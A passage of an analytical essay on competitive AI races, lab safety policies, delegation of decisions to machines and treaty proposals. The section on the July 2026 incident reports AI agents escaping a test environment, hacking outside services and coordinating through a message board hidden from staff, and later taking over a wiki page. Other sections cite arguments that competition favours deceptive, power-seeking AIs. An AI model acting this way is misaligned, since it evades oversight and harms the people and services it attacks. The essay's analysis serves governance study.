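The teams in Armstrong's model race once and can't make agreements. If two teams know neither their own capability nor each other's, and μ and e are both 1, each has an expected payoff of 0.25 in equilibrium. If both promised complete safety and kept the promise, each would get 0.5. If only one kept its promise, the other would do best by cutting its safety to about 82 percent, which would give it a two-thirds chance of winning and a payoff of 0.544. Cheating would gain it only 0.044. A penalty worth 5 percent of the prize would be enough to prevent this if cheats were always caught, or 9 percent if inspectors caught half of them. Inspectors would still have to catch them before the machine was finished.

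Repeated play could have a similar effect. If the same teams raced to build one generation of AI after another, a team that cheated would gain 0.044 once and lose 0.25 in every later generation. But the threat of those losses no longer deters cheating if everyone knows which generation will be the last.

A treaty can also offer rewards. *The IAEA Solution* describes a pact in which the leading country shares other discoveries and the trailing country gives up the dangerous technology. The pact needs no outside enforcer if both sides gain by keeping it. When the rewards for coming first are high, whether the pact can work depends on how far ahead the leader is.

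The assumption that losing is as bad as a disaster makes the results look worse than they might be. Suppose that losing to a rival is as bad as winning is good, and that a catastrophe is nine times as bad as losing. Enmity is then only 0.2 on the model's scale. With μ at 1 and no information, teams choose complete safety whether there are two or five of them. Two teams that know only their own capabilities still run a 44 percent risk of disaster, compared with 67 percent at full enmity. If they also know each other's capabilities, the risk is 19 percent. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026) also allows for an uncontrolled superintelligence being worse than domination by a rival, and argues that self-interest could then lead countries to a moratorium. This requires leaders to believe that the catastrophe is possible and to consider it that much worse than losing.

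Precautions may also cost less speed than the model assumes. A reader in *ai arms race*, an online discussion of the paper, suggested that teams need some kinds of safety for their AI to work well in the real world. Suppose each unit of safety lowers a team's score by only k instead of 1. The same derivation gives

s = μ/(nek).

With k at one half and μ and e at 1, two teams choose complete safety, and five teams run a 60 percent risk instead of an 80 percent risk. Teams adopt a precaution without an agreement if it improves performance. Precautions that help only with rare disasters, or with machines more capable than any yet built, are less likely to do so.

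The race models show that competition can make rivals choose less safety than they would choose together. This happens when the prize is large, the contest is close, precautions take a lot of time or money, and no rival can rely on the others' restraint. Evidence on whether real people behave this way has to come from experiments, including *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), and from the record of AI companies.

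The models can't show that competition makes control impossible. In Armstrong's model, any team can have complete safety if it accepts a lower chance of winning. If even the most careful team instead ran a 20 percent risk of disaster, the equilibrium level of safety wouldn't change, because the added risk would reduce the value of winning and the loss from carelessness in the same proportion. Two teams with μ and e both equal to 1 would then run a 60 percent risk. Ending the competition would reduce that to 20 percent, and only better methods of control could lower it further.

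## How people and AI companies behave under competition

In the race models, rivals cut safety because it is mathematically their best choice. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (July 2026), Elias Fernández Domingos and The Anh Han tested what real people do. They recruited 471 people online, and 340 finished. Each played a company racing against one stranger.

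### A race between two strangers

In every round, both players chose at the same time between safe development, which moved them forward one step, and unsafe development, which moved them one and a half. The race lasted at least five rounds. After that, each round had a 20 percent chance of being the last, so the average race was nine rounds long. Players could see both sides' last moves, earnings, risk and progress. They earned these points in each round:

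| Player's choice | Rival plays safe | Rival plays unsafe |
|---|---|---|
| Safe | 1 | 0.6 |
| Unsafe | 2.4 | 2 |

Whoever was ahead at the end won another 100 points, worth £2, and tied players split the prize. But a winner who had played unsafe might suffer a setback and lose everything earned in the race. The chance of a setback rose in proportion to the share of rounds the winner had played unsafe, up to 10, 60 or 90 percent, depending on the group. In the 60 percent group, a winner who played unsafe in a third of the rounds had a 20 percent chance of a setback.

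The prize was large enough that players could expect more points by being slightly less careful than a careful rival, so it would have been surprising if everyone had been careful. In a nine-round race against a rival who always plays safe, a single unsafe round is enough to win. Even in the 90 percent group, that round carries only a 10 percent risk of a setback, and the player can expect about 99 points, compared with 59 for always playing safe.

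From the second round on, players chose unsafe development 64 percent of the time in the 10 percent group and 56 percent of the time in both the 60 and 90 percent groups. Before collecting data, the researchers predicted that people would be more careful at 90 percent than at 60, and that their taste for gambling would affect their choices. The data supported neither prediction.

The rival's last move mattered more. In the simplest analysis, the odds that a player chose unsafe development were 2.4 times as high if the rival had just done so, enough to raise a 50 percent chance to about 70 percent. The researchers looked for this effect only after their predictions had failed, but an effect this large is unlikely to be a fluke. Its strength is less clear. The analysis they had planned in advance accounts for some pairs being more reckless than others throughout. In that analysis, a rival's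 unsafe move raised the odds by only about a third for players who had just played safe, and the result narrowly missed statistical significance.

The experiment is fair evidence that people match a rival's carelessness, but poor evidence for the effect in the paper's title, that falling behind makes people careless. When both players had just played safe, each step a player was behind raised the odds of an unsafe choice by about a third. This effect was barely significant, and only when the analysis accounted for first-round choices. Among players who had just played unsafe, the estimated effect was the opposite, with those in the lead somewhat more likely to play unsafe again.

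It also can't show how much carelessness competition causes, because every player had a rival and there was no comparison group of people who developed their technology alone. A setback harmed no one outside the race, as in Han's earlier simulations. Carelessness was hardly a failure in the 10 percent group, where two players who were always careless could expect slightly more than two who were always careful (61 points each instead of 59).

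Players had two minutes for each decision and a few pounds at stake, while companies have boards, regulators and reputations. The tendency to copy a rival probably does generalise, since people also do it in many experiments on the repeated prisoner's dilemma. But players were also more likely to play safe when their rival had just done so, which means copying can spread caution as well as carelessness.

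### What AI experts expect

*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) is a Delphi study, in which experts can revise their answers after reading one another's anonymous reasons. Between September and November 2025, 272 AI experts in 37 countries estimated the probability of five levels of harm from 24 kinds of AI risk over the next five years. One risk was "competitive dynamics", in which companies or states race for advantage and become more likely to release unsafe systems. The experts put the chance of a catastrophe from this at 16.6 percent on average if companies and governments carried on as they were. Only dangerous AI capabilities and AI-enabled weapons and cyberattacks had as high an average severity.

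"Catastrophe" here includes anything that causes more than a million deaths or a financial loss of over $100 billion, so it can be much milder than extinction. One participant pointed out that a million software engineers losing their jobs for a year would count. The experts rated only the risks they specialised in, and people who worry about a risk are probably more likely to specialise in it.

Comparing the panel's answers with each other is more informative than the 16.6 percent itself. The experts also estimated the risks if organisations and governments made practical, cost-effective efforts to reduce them. The chance of catastrophe from competition then fell by more than half, to about 7 percent, while the chances from dangerous capabilities and from weapons and cyberattacks each fell from about 21 percent to 12. The panel thought competition was dangerous but, unlike Good in 1998,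 didn't think it was beyond remedy.

That scenario depends on people making the effort, and competition is a major reason they might not. One participant expected AI companies to behave like car and chemical companies, which have released products they knew were likely to do harm. Another thought developers could easily make the race less intense by setting up a jointly owned insurance company that would police its members.

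### Why companies that fear AI build it

In May 2015 Sam Altman, now the chief executive of OpenAI, wrote to Elon Musk that the answer to whether anyone could stop humanity from developing AI was "almost definitely not". If it was going to happen anyway, he thought, it would be "good for someone other than Google to do it first". He suggested a "Manhattan Project for AI" whose technology would belong to the world through a nonprofit. He and Musk founded OpenAI with others that December. The email became public through Musk's later lawsuit against the company.

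Anthropic, which former OpenAI employees founded in 2021, gives a similar reason for its existence. In the constitution it published for its model Claude in January 2026, it calls its position "a calculated bet" and argues that if powerful AI is coming regardless, developers who focus on safety should be at the frontier instead of leaving it to others. Its *Core Views on AI Safety* (2023) adds that some safety problems may appear only in the most capable systems, so researchers need access to those systems.

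Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, writes in his essay *The Adolescence of Technology* (January 2026) that stopping AI development, or even slowing it substantially, is "fundamentally untenable". He argues that the recipe for powerful AI is so simple that if one company didn't build it, others would do so nearly as fast, and that if every company in the democracies stopped, authoritarian countries would carry on. But he thinks democracies could gain a few years for more careful work by denying those countries advanced chips.

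This reasoning is sound if others would build the machine anyway, if the newcomer is safer than they are, and if its entry doesn't speed them up. Let w be the chance that the newcomer builds the machine first, p the chance that its machine causes a catastrophe, and d the same chance for a rival's machine. Suppose the newcomer's entry makes the rivals hurry, which adds x to their risk. If they would certainly have built the machine anyway, entry lowers the overall risk when

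wp + (1 − w)(d + x) < d, that is, when x < w(d − p)/(1 − w).

Suppose a newcomer has a one in four chance of building superintelligence first, with a 10 percent risk of catastrophe if it does, compared with 20 percent if a rival does. Its entry may also hurry its rivals and raise their risk. If somebody would have built superintelligence anyway, entry makes the world safer only if it raises the rivals' risk by less than 3.3 percentage points. If there was a 10 percent chance that nobody would have built it without the newcomer, and entry makes it certain that somebody will, the limit falls to 0.7 points. If that chance was above 12.5 percent, entry makes the world less safe even if it doesn't hurry the rivals.

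Altman had good reason to think that others would build the machine, because Google had bought DeepMind, which aimed to build general intelligence, the year before. But founders acting on this argument have since created some of the competitors they were worried about. Altman and Musk founded OpenAI as a counterweight to Google, dissatisfied OpenAI employees founded Anthropic, and Musk founded xAI after leaving OpenAI. With each new company, the next founder could more plausibly say that somebody would build the machine anyway.

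Amodei's point about authoritarian countries matters most if all American companies stop, and it is uncertain whether China would then continue. He also argues that others would build the technology nearly as fast without Anthropic. If so, a single company has little effect on when it arrives, and Anthropic helps only by building AI more safely or leading others to do so.

Most of the evidence that it does comes from the company itself. Anthropic (2026) says its Responsible Scaling Policy, a voluntary set of rules on the safeguards that more capable models need, led it to develop better filters against requests for help with chemical and biological weapons. It also says OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted broadly similar rules within months. If its example caused this, a newcomer can make its rivals safer, and x could even be negative. But the British government was asking companies for such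 policies at the same time, before its AI safety summit in November 2023, so Anthropic can't take all the credit.

A company founded to be safer than its competitors also has to stay safer as it competes with them. OpenAI's founders presented it in 2015 as the responsible alternative to Google. Within six years, some of its employees had left to start Anthropic, which they intended to be more responsible than OpenAI. Both companies remained under the competitive pressure that had justified founding them.

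The hardest condition to defend is that entering the race doesn't speed up the other companies. After OpenAI released the chatbot ChatGPT in November 2022, Google's management declared a "code red" and brought out a competitor within months. Satya Nadella, the chief executive of Microsoft, OpenAI's main investor, said of Google that he wanted people to know "we made them dance". Anthropic was more cautious at first. According to *Core Views on AI Safety*, it had trained the first version of Claude by the spring of 2022 but kept it for research until the best public systems were closer to it in capability. Anthropic avoided starting a rush by waiting, but the release of ChatGPT set one off a few months later.

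Anthropic now competes at the frontier and has rules for what it will do if it takes the lead. Nobody can rerun the past decade without OpenAI and Anthropic to measure how much they sped up other companies, but after Google's reaction to ChatGPT, it would be rash to assume the effect was close to zero. The people deciding whether building is the responsible choice stand to become very rich if they decide it is. They may still be right, but their financial interest is a reason for someone else to check their judgment.

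### Safety promises that depend on rivals

Both companies have written competitors into their safety rules. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, as revised in April 2025, requires safeguards for systems that could significantly increase the risk of severe harm. OpenAI may lower these requirements if it can "rigorously confirm" that another developer has released such a system without comparable safeguards. It must then meet three conditions:

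- It judges that the change "does not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm".
- It must "publicly acknowledge that we are making the adjustment".
- It keeps its safeguards "at a level more protective than the other AI developer" and shares information to support that claim.

OpenAI says that a careless rival raises the baseline risk in the world, which limits how much OpenAI's own safeguards can achieve. Fortune (2025) reported that the physicist Max Tegmark, who heads the Future of Life Institute, was among those who criticised the revised framework.

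The reasoning works best for misuse. If a terrorist can already get instructions for a weapon from one company's model, another company's refusal to provide them does less to prevent an attack. The reasoning works badly for models that might cause a disaster by themselves, because each one is a separate danger. If two models each have an independent 5 percent chance of causing a disaster, releasing the second raises the total risk from 5 percent to almost 10. A strict reading of the first condition would therefore rule out weaker safeguards against misalignment, however careless the rival was, but OpenAI itself judges whether the condition is met.

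The third condition prevents OpenAI from becoming the least careful developer, but would allow it to be only slightly more careful than the worst one. If every company adopted the same clause, the least careful company could lead all the others to become almost as careless.

Anthropic made a bigger change. Its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) describes a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without measures to "keep risks below acceptable levels". In February 2026 the company replaced this commitment with a list of measures it will take whatever other companies do, and a list of more demanding measures it recommends for the whole industry. It "cannot commit to following them unilaterally", according to the current version, *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026).

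An appendix sets out how Anthropic's commitments would depend on its competitors' behaviour. The strongest commitments concern "highly capable" models, roughly those that could replace all of the company's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost or dramatically accelerate AI progress.

| Situation | What Anthropic promises |
|---|---|
| It has or will soon have such a model, with "clear evidence that no other competitor will soon develop such a model" | To delay as needed until there is a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer believes it has a significant lead |
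| It has "strong evidence" that all competitors with such models, or about to have them, can make strong arguments that the risk is contained | To match or exceed their overall reduction of risk, delaying as needed |
| It has "strong evidence" that a competitor uses a significantly better safeguard, which Anthropic could adopt at similar or lower cost | To make a "significant effort" to match it, without necessarily delaying |

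None of these promises commits Anthropic to delay in a close race in which at least one competitor is careless, which is where the race models predict the greatest danger. Anthropic does say in the policy that it "would strongly consider pausing" in cases the table doesn't cover. It also admits that it will often lack the information to tell which situation it is in. Since the first two promises require clear or strong evidence about rivals, the company will usually be free to continue when it is uncertain.

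Anthropic mainly argues that one company's pause could make the world less safe, because developers "with the weakest protections would set the pace" and careful companies would be unable to do safety research. It says that "this situation has not yet arisen" but looks likely enough to prepare for. Anthropic gave up the stricter rule because of what it expected competitors to do, and such expectations can also make restraint fail in a trust dilemma.

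In its February announcement, Anthropic also gave reasons other than competition. It wrote that tests often couldn't show whether a model had crossed a danger threshold, and that the American government had become less interested in AI safety. It added that some of the safeguards might be impossible for any company to build alone, and cited a report in which the research organisation RAND called the highest standard of security against theft "currently not possible". A company without rivals would face these problems too, but it could wait for better tests and security without anyone overtaking it.

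One executive more bluntly asked why the company should make unilateral commitments "if competitors are blazing ahead", according to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*. The change may have been smaller than it looked. *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a personal post by someone at Anthropic, points out that earlier versions of the policy had always allowed the company to revise key commitments if other developers didn't adopt similar ones. A reader of the post replied that an earlier explanation of such policies had promised to delay development "if needed", and that it would be strange to take this as applying only if everyone else delayed too.

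GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, an outside assessment, says it is better for a company to be honest about its constraints than to make promises it can't keep, but warns that others may use the change as an excuse to weaken their own commitments. The warning is reasonable, because a conditional promise restrains rivals only if they believe the company will respond to their caution with more of its own. Announcing that it expects them to be careless could make them less cautious.

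### A pause and outside evaluators

Six months after Anthropic's revision, OpenAI paused some of its training without waiting for its rivals. In July 2026 its models had broken out of a test environment and hacked the AI company Hugging Face and four other services. OpenAI also had early evidence that an unreleased model, Astra, might be able to carry out cyberattacks at the level labeled "Critical" in OpenAI's framework. According to OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), the company stopped reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for release, and kept its largest planned training run on hold after that. New monitoring uses about a fifth as much computing power as the work it monitors.

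*OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (Forlini, 2026) reports that the pause was the first time OpenAI had halted parts of AI development over safety concerns. Its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, said it was important to start building tools to coordinate the pace of development "across labs and across countries". In November, OpenAI then proposed agreed limits on capability.

The pause contradicts the strongest version of the competition claim, that a company in a race can never stop alone. But it was short compared with the pauses recommended in the timing models, and with the year that rivals might need to catch up. Work on customer products also continued, and after the hack OpenAI had to protect its reputation as well as the public. The pause shows that a company can accept a short delay after a visible accident, but nobody has yet tested whether it would accept a year's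 delay because of a danger that had not caused an accident.

Some companies have also given outside evaluators access. In *An update on independent evaluators* (October 2026), Anthropic announced that it had given six people from the nonprofit evaluator METR access similar to an employee's. Anthropic can't veto their reports, though it can require narrow redactions. In *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (November 2026), OpenAI announced agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. The evaluators' staff work within an agreed scope and publish independently, but OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask them to delay publication.

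METR now works inside both Anthropic and OpenAI, and a company that cared only about speed and secrecy would be unlikely to invite outside evaluators. Their reports could make conditional promises more useful, because Anthropic's promises depend on evidence about competitors that it often doesn't have. Independent reporting also matters because companies may not disclose incidents themselves. In September, Fortune (2026) reported evidence that another group of OpenAI's agents had taken over a German wiki page and that the company had failed to disclose it. But the agreements with evaluators cover only two developers, and evaluators who find something alarming can publish it but can't stop the work.

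### Pressure and loss of control

The safety policies are direct evidence of competitive pressure, because two leading companies have put in writing that a rival's behaviour can change how careful they are. This is a partial loss of control over development, since each company believes it can't safely set its own pace, but it doesn't show that anyone has lost control of an AI system.

The July break-in was a real but temporary loss of control over AI agents. OpenAI staff said at a security conference that the agents had worked together for months before the attack, leaving notes for one another on a message board that employees didn't know about. Once the company found out, it could still halt the models, change their environment and decide which work to restart. People might not be able to do that with a superintelligence.

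The public evidence doesn't establish that the race caused the break-in. OpenAI had not applied its monitoring to every run in which models could use tools, and wider monitoring uses computing power that it could otherwise spend on getting ahead. This looks like the skimping that the race models predict, but companies without rivals also skimp on precautions and miss dangers they didn't expect. In its August statement, OpenAI said it had concentrated on the runs it considered riskiest. It did not say whether it left the others out to save time or money, or because nobody there thought the agents would talk to each other.

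## Handing decisions to machines in order to keep up

Governments and companies that hand decisions to machines to keep up with rivals could lose control even if no machine rebelled and nobody skipped a safety test. Cade described this danger in 1966, in passages that lukeprog reproduces.

### Mechanical ministers

Cade reasoned that building a machine with superhuman intelligence would take a major national effort, and that a nation that had spent so much would want full use of it and let it make major policy decisions. Restricting the machine's information would make those decisions worse, but without restrictions "the entire control of the nation would virtually be surrendered" to it. Some nation was still sure to build one, because a nation led by such a machine would quickly come to dominate the world. The other major nations would then have to hand control to "mechanical ministers"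 too, or be dominated by those that had. Cade expected a single dictatorship over the whole Earth eventually.

Cade's dilemma about information is the weakest part of his argument. Intelligence services know a great many secrets and still only advise, and a machine could do the same. The argument needs the further premise that a nation gains a decisive advantage by acting on the machine's advice without checking it. Cade also assumed that the machine's decisions would serve the nation it governed.

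In D. F. Jones's novel *Colossus*, also from 1966, the American president puts the country's nuclear missiles under the control of a computer sealed inside a mountain, because it reacts faster than any general and has no emotions. The Soviet Union has built a similar machine. The two computers demand to be linked, and when the governments cut the link, the computers launch missiles to get it restored. The plot depends on this rebellion, but the president had already given up control on the first day for an ordinary strategic reason.

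### When human review becomes the bottleneck

Handing over decisions starts to pay when machines decide faster than people and at least as well. Suppose that a machine takes m minutes to prepare a decision and a person takes h minutes to check it. The check makes each decision take

1 + h/m

times as long. If the machine needs ten hours and the person one, the check adds a tenth to the total. If the machine needs one minute, the same check makes the decision take 61 times as long. The company can hire more reviewers to handle more decisions at once, but this doesn't help when each decision depends on the last, as in a battle or a fast market.

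Human review may also stop improving the decisions. In 2005 two amateur chess players with three computers won a tournament open to any combination of grandmasters and machines. Chess programs are now so strong that a person who overrules one usually makes the move worse. Politics has no test like winning a chess game to show that a machine decides better, because people disagree about what a good decision is.

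In *Gradual Disempowerment*, Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) expect companies that keep strict human oversight to fall behind those that don't, possibly until they can no longer compete. They expect the same of countries that rely on people for defence, economic development or regulation. They also think people will stop learning skills that machines are about to acquire. That would make the change hard to reverse, since a company that had trained no junior staff for ten years would have nobody able to check the machines' work.

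### Institutions that stop needing people

Kulveit and colleagues argue that economies, states and cultures serve people because people steer them deliberately, for example by voting or boycotting a company, and because they depend on people's work. About 60 percent of American output goes to pay for labour, and consumers, who mostly live on their wages, account for about 70 percent of spending. Governments need taxpayers, as well as soldiers and officials who can refuse an order. If AI did the work, paid the taxes and policed the streets, a government could neglect its citizens and still function.

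In the milder outcome the paper describes, people stay rich but lose influence over where the economy and the state are going. In the worse one, people eventually can't afford necessities because machines outbid them for land, energy and raw materials.

Attempts to repair one institution may weaken another. If a government taxes AI profits and pays everybody an income, people have money again, but they now depend on a government that no longer needs their taxes.

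The paper's historical evidence for this is "rentier states", which live on oil or similar revenue and can ignore their citizens. The pattern has exceptions. Norway grew rich from oil and remained a democracy, probably because its institutions were strong before the money arrived. Retired people do little paid work, yet they keep their property, and politicians compete for their votes. But Norway's government still needs Norwegian officials and soldiers, so neither case shows what would happen if a state needed nobody.

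In *Why do we need social singularity?*, the philosopher Jedlička (2026) objects that the scenario includes only feedback that makes matters worse. Society slides towards catastrophe "without meaningful opposition". He would expect political movements, open conflict and countries that adopt AI at different speeds, any of which could slow or reverse the trend. He cites the historian Alex Roland's comparison of technology to an open door, which people can decide not to go through.

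Jedlička's objection is only partly fair to Kulveit and colleagues, who do consider resistance. They argue that companies would use their growing wealth to turn policy and public opinion against it. That could happen, but they don't show that the companies' influence would outweigh strikes, elections and bans. The objection is more convincing for companies under one government than for rival states, because voters can forbid every company in their country to drop human review but have no authority over a foreign army.

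### Natural selection among companies and machines

Dan Hendrycks, who later co-wrote *Superintelligence Strategy*, made a more general argument in *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* (2023). Natural selection requires only that things vary, that new versions inherit features from old ones, and that some versions spread more than others. AI systems meet all three conditions, because developers build new models from old ones and customers adopt those that work best. Hendrycks concluded that competition between companies and between armies would favour systems that take over human roles, deceive people and gather power.

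Maarten Boudry and Simon Friederich replied in *The Selfish Machine?* (2024) that AI development is more like domestication. Developers can select for obedience, as dog breeders have selected for docility, so machines need not become selfish even in a fiercely competitive market. They agreed that AIs that reproduced without human supervision could be very dangerous.

Their reply answers the claim about the machines' character well. But the companies doing the breeding also compete with each other, and a company with perfectly obedient AIs may lose to one that lets equally obedient AIs act unchecked. Selection among companies is therefore enough to remove people from decisions, whatever the machines are like.

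How quickly this happens depends on the size of the advantage. Suppose that companies without human review start with 1 percent of an industry and grow faster than the rest by d a year. They reach half of it after

ln(99) / d

years. With an advantage of 2 percentage points, that takes 230 years, which leaves plenty of time for new laws. With an advantage of 20 points it takes 23 years. The change would be faster if managers copied successful rivals instead of waiting for their own companies to shrink.

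### When competition decides the future

In *Will Humanity Choose Its Future?*, Assadi defines an "evolutionary future" as one in which competition takes the world in a direction that almost nobody would have chosen. His main example is the rise of farming. Early farmers were more malnourished and diseased than hunter-gatherers, but farming fed more people from the same land, so farmers tended to win when the two fought over territory. Hunter-gatherers had to move, die or take up farming, whichever way of life they preferred.

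Assadi names three conditions that could prevent such a future:

- A world government could forbid practices that give their users an advantage but that almost nobody wants.
- Rivals could agree among themselves to avoid such practices. In the 1970s, fishers in Alanya, Turkey, stopped overfishing by rotating through assigned spots and policing the scheme themselves, and states have jointly limited the chemicals that damage the ozone layer.
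- Defence could become so much easier than attack that a group could safely ignore its rivals. The Andaman Islanders could remain hunter-gatherers while farmers had no ships able to reach them.

Any of these would let a country keep people in charge even if that made it slower. Nuclear weapons already give some countries a little of the third kind of protection. As Assadi notes, North Korea's economy is about a twentieth the size of South Korea's, but its weapons give it far more influence than its economy alone would. A nuclear power that insisted on human decisions might therefore fall behind economically without being at anyone's mercy, unless a rival's superintelligence could defeat its deterrent.

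If an evolutionary future is certain when all three conditions are absent, its probability is at least

P(no world government) × P(no strong coordination) × P(no strong defensive advantage),

where each factor after the first assumes that the earlier conditions have failed. Assadi gives no numbers of his own. Someone who puts the three factors at 80, 70 and 60 percent should put the probability at 34 percent or more, provided that humanity doesn't first go extinct or lose power to uncontrolled AI. To get the product below 1 percent with equal factors, one would have to think each condition more than 78 percent likely to hold. Assadi's point is that few people have good grounds for such confidence.

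The 34 percent product is a minimum only if competition always determines the outcome when nothing on the list restrains it, and Assadi himself gives evidence that it doesn't. Many countries restrict nuclear power more heavily than fossil fuels, although nuclear power is generally safer and the restrictions probably cost them money. He suspects that technology now changes too fast for competition to eliminate such practices, but that competition might do so once progress slows. If competition had only an even chance of determining the outcome, the 34 percent would fall to 17.

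The remedies also have drawbacks. A world government could become a tyranny with no outside rivals to expose its failures. Assadi thinks promoting agreements between states may be more promising.

Assadi also describes how people could choose their future by delegating. AGI systems that made the most important decisions and enforced the laws might indefinitely preserve the goals people had given them. He would count this as humanity choosing its future if "some group of humans" had decided on the goals. This standard is low, since the group could be the board of one company, but it distinguishes deliberately handing over authority from doing so for fear of falling behind a rival.

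### When human oversight pays

Competition rewards delegation only when human review costs a company more than it saves. Let e be the chance that the machine makes a serious error, c the share of these errors that a reviewer catches, L the harm from each one, and b the share of that harm for which the company has to pay. If the review costs k, including the delay, it pays when

c × e × b × L > k.

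Suppose a machine makes a $10 million error once in 10,000 decisions, and reviewers catch half of these errors. Review then prevents an average of $500 of harm per decision. If reviewing each decision costs $100, a company will keep doing it when the law makes the company pay for more than a fifth of the harm. Stricter liability can therefore make a company that reviews decisions more profitable than one that doesn't.

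Careless companies sometimes suffer in the market even without legal penalties. In August 2012, faulty software at the trading firm Knight Capital sent many unintended orders and lost about $440 million in 45 minutes. By the end of the year, a rival had agreed to buy the firm. Customers can also favor companies that offer human service. The payments company Klarna boasted that its chatbot did the work of 700 employees, but began hiring people again in 2025 after its chief executive admitted that quality had suffered.

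A rule that imposes the same delay on everyone removes the penalty for being slow. After share prices collapsed and recovered within minutes in May 2010, American regulators introduced five-minute trading halts for any stock whose price had moved sharply. No trader fell behind by waiting, because the others had to wait too.

These examples refute the claim that competition always favours delegation, but most of them depend on the machines making mistakes. Suppose the machine in the calculation improves until it makes a serious error only once in 100,000 decisions. Review then prevents $50 of harm and costs $100, so the company will drop the review even if it is liable for all the harm. Liability is also a poor deterrent to catastrophe, because a company can't pay out more than it owns. After Knight Capital's losses, trading firms relied on better automatic limits rather than going back to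 human traders.

Once machines rarely err, people keep the final say only if they value it enough to accept higher costs or more deaths. A law can express that preference within one country. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology* argues that technology does not determine its own course, and predicts that AI will transform the economy over decades, with institutions shaping the result. That pace would leave time to pass such laws. But the essay considers the usual concept of superintelligence incoherent, so it offers little help with the case that worried Cade.

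### The dispute of November 2026

Some people who build AI already think handing control to it is inevitable. *Handing over humanity* (Teslo, 2026) quotes an unnamed builder at a large AI company who expects a benevolent AI to rule humanity permanently. He said this was not his preferred outcome, but "I cannot see any other option for where humanity will go".

Dean Ball, OpenAI's head of strategic futures, calls this the industry's "silent consensus". He attacked it in a lecture at Harvard in October and adapted the lecture into an essay, *The Silent Consensus*, the following month. The essay gives his own views, not necessarily OpenAI's. According to The Harvard Crimson's *OpenAI Executive Dean Ball Rejects “Silent Consensus” That AI Will Sideline Humans* (2026), he said people hold this view because they "share the intuition that it is inevitable", not because they think it is good. He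 argued that if someone who held it five or ten years ago had been told what today's AI can do, they would have predicted far more unemployment and loss of human power than has occurred.

Ball's evidence counts against the belief that people lose their roles as soon as machines can perform them. It is weaker evidence about the longer run, because companies may be slow to reorganise. He conceded that if autonomous AI companies begin to beat human ones, "many foundational tenets of liberalism may well have to go out the window". But he is right to object to the sense that a handover is inevitable. Jedlička compares such beliefs to a bank run, in which customers ruin a sound bank because they expect it to fail. If every company expects a handover, none has much reason to make sacrifices to prevent one.

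In *Rival AI leaders push back against Anthropic vision of surrendering human agency* (Axios, 25 November), Mills (2026) cited people familiar with internal discussions who said some Anthropic employees think humanity will, and in many cases should, hand authority to superintelligent systems. In this view, refusing to hand over control becomes irrational or even unethical once AI is demonstrably better than any person at curing diseases or preventing disasters. An Anthropic spokesperson replied that Amodei had often advocated human control and that the company trains Claude not to undermine human oversight.

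Executives at other AI companies had been speaking against a handover without naming Anthropic. Alexandr Wang, who leads AI at Meta, wrote, "We should not be okay with a 'handover' of society to AI." Altman said, "I want people to have the agency over the future." *Anthropic CEO warns against handing human control over to AI* (Castro, 2026, Newsweek) reports that he called a gradual handover a "terrible idea" at a conference that month.

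Amodei wrote the same day that it was "absurd" to suggest he wanted people to surrender their free will to AI, but Axios stood by its report. He argued that neither efficiency nor security could justify giving up "legitimacy or self-determination". He distinguished between letting AI govern society, which he opposes, and letting it complete a task such as driving a car or designing a cancer drug, which he often favours because it would save lives. He also said it might make sense to slow or stop automation that severely disrupts jobs, or that lets AI build more powerful AI without enough supervision.

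He accused rival executives of repeating slogans about human control "without actually doing anything different in their products" (Mills, 2026, *Anthropic CEO pushes back on Axios reporting on AI and free will*). Mustafa Suleyman of Microsoft agreed (Constantin, 2026, *Amodei says he does not want to ‘surrender human free will’*). Both sides had commercial reasons to sound reassuring. Some AI leaders privately feared that talk of a handover was adding to a public backlash, and Anthropic had gone public only a week earlier.

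Wang, Altman and Amodei all say they oppose letting AI govern society, and all three work for companies whose products automate more and more decisions. Amodei's distinction is clear for a single car or drug, but less useful for the process Kulveit and colleagues describe, in which nobody ever votes to let AI govern. A ministry might let AI draft its rules, assess its claimants and advise its minister, each as a separate task, and the minister may then no longer be able to tell whether the advice is good.

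Those involved in the quarrel also said little about what to do when a rival hands more decisions to machines. In its statement five days later, OpenAI wrote that commercial competition "helps prevent a concentration of power". Competition may keep power from concentrating in one company, but it can also take decisions away from people in all of them. Amodei had addressed the question of rivals directly in February, arguing in a CBS interview that Mills cites that fully autonomous weapons may eventually be needed to defend democracy if its adversaries deploy them first. This is Cade's argument applied to armies. If democracies follow it, their adversaries will determine when they let weapons fire without a human decision.

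## Ways of keeping control among rivals

A government that doesn't want its rivals to determine how fast it develops superintelligence has to change what they do or get far enough ahead to ignore them. It could agree with them to stop development, threaten to sabotage their projects, use the time a lead gives it to work on safety, or develop the technology jointly with them.

### A treaty to stop

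The most detailed plan for stopping is *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, published in November 2025 by four researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which Yudkowsky co-founded. Under the plan, the United States and China would lead a coalition that halted progress towards superintelligence, possibly for decades, while people went on using existing AI.

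The draft limits the number of arithmetic operations that developers may use to train a model. Training with fewer than 10²² operations would be unrestricted, training with between 10²² and 10²⁴ would require approval and monitoring, and training with more than 10²⁴ would be illegal. That upper limit is a thousandth of Aguirre's ceiling. The Chinese model DeepSeek-R1 took about 4 × 10²⁴ operations and OpenAI's gpt-oss-120B about 5 × 10²⁴, so both would have exceeded it.

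Inspectors would count chips because they can't see computing operations directly. Frontier training takes thousands of specialised chips, and few companies can make them. The coalition would track new chips from the factory and look for those already sold, using sales records, electricity consumption, spies, whistleblowers and inspections. Anybody with more than the equivalent of 16 Nvidia H100 chips, which together cost about $500,000 in 2025, would have to keep them in a monitored facility. At first, inspectors would need physical access to the chips to tell whether they were running an old model or training a new one. Tamper-resistant devices on the chips might later do some of this checking.

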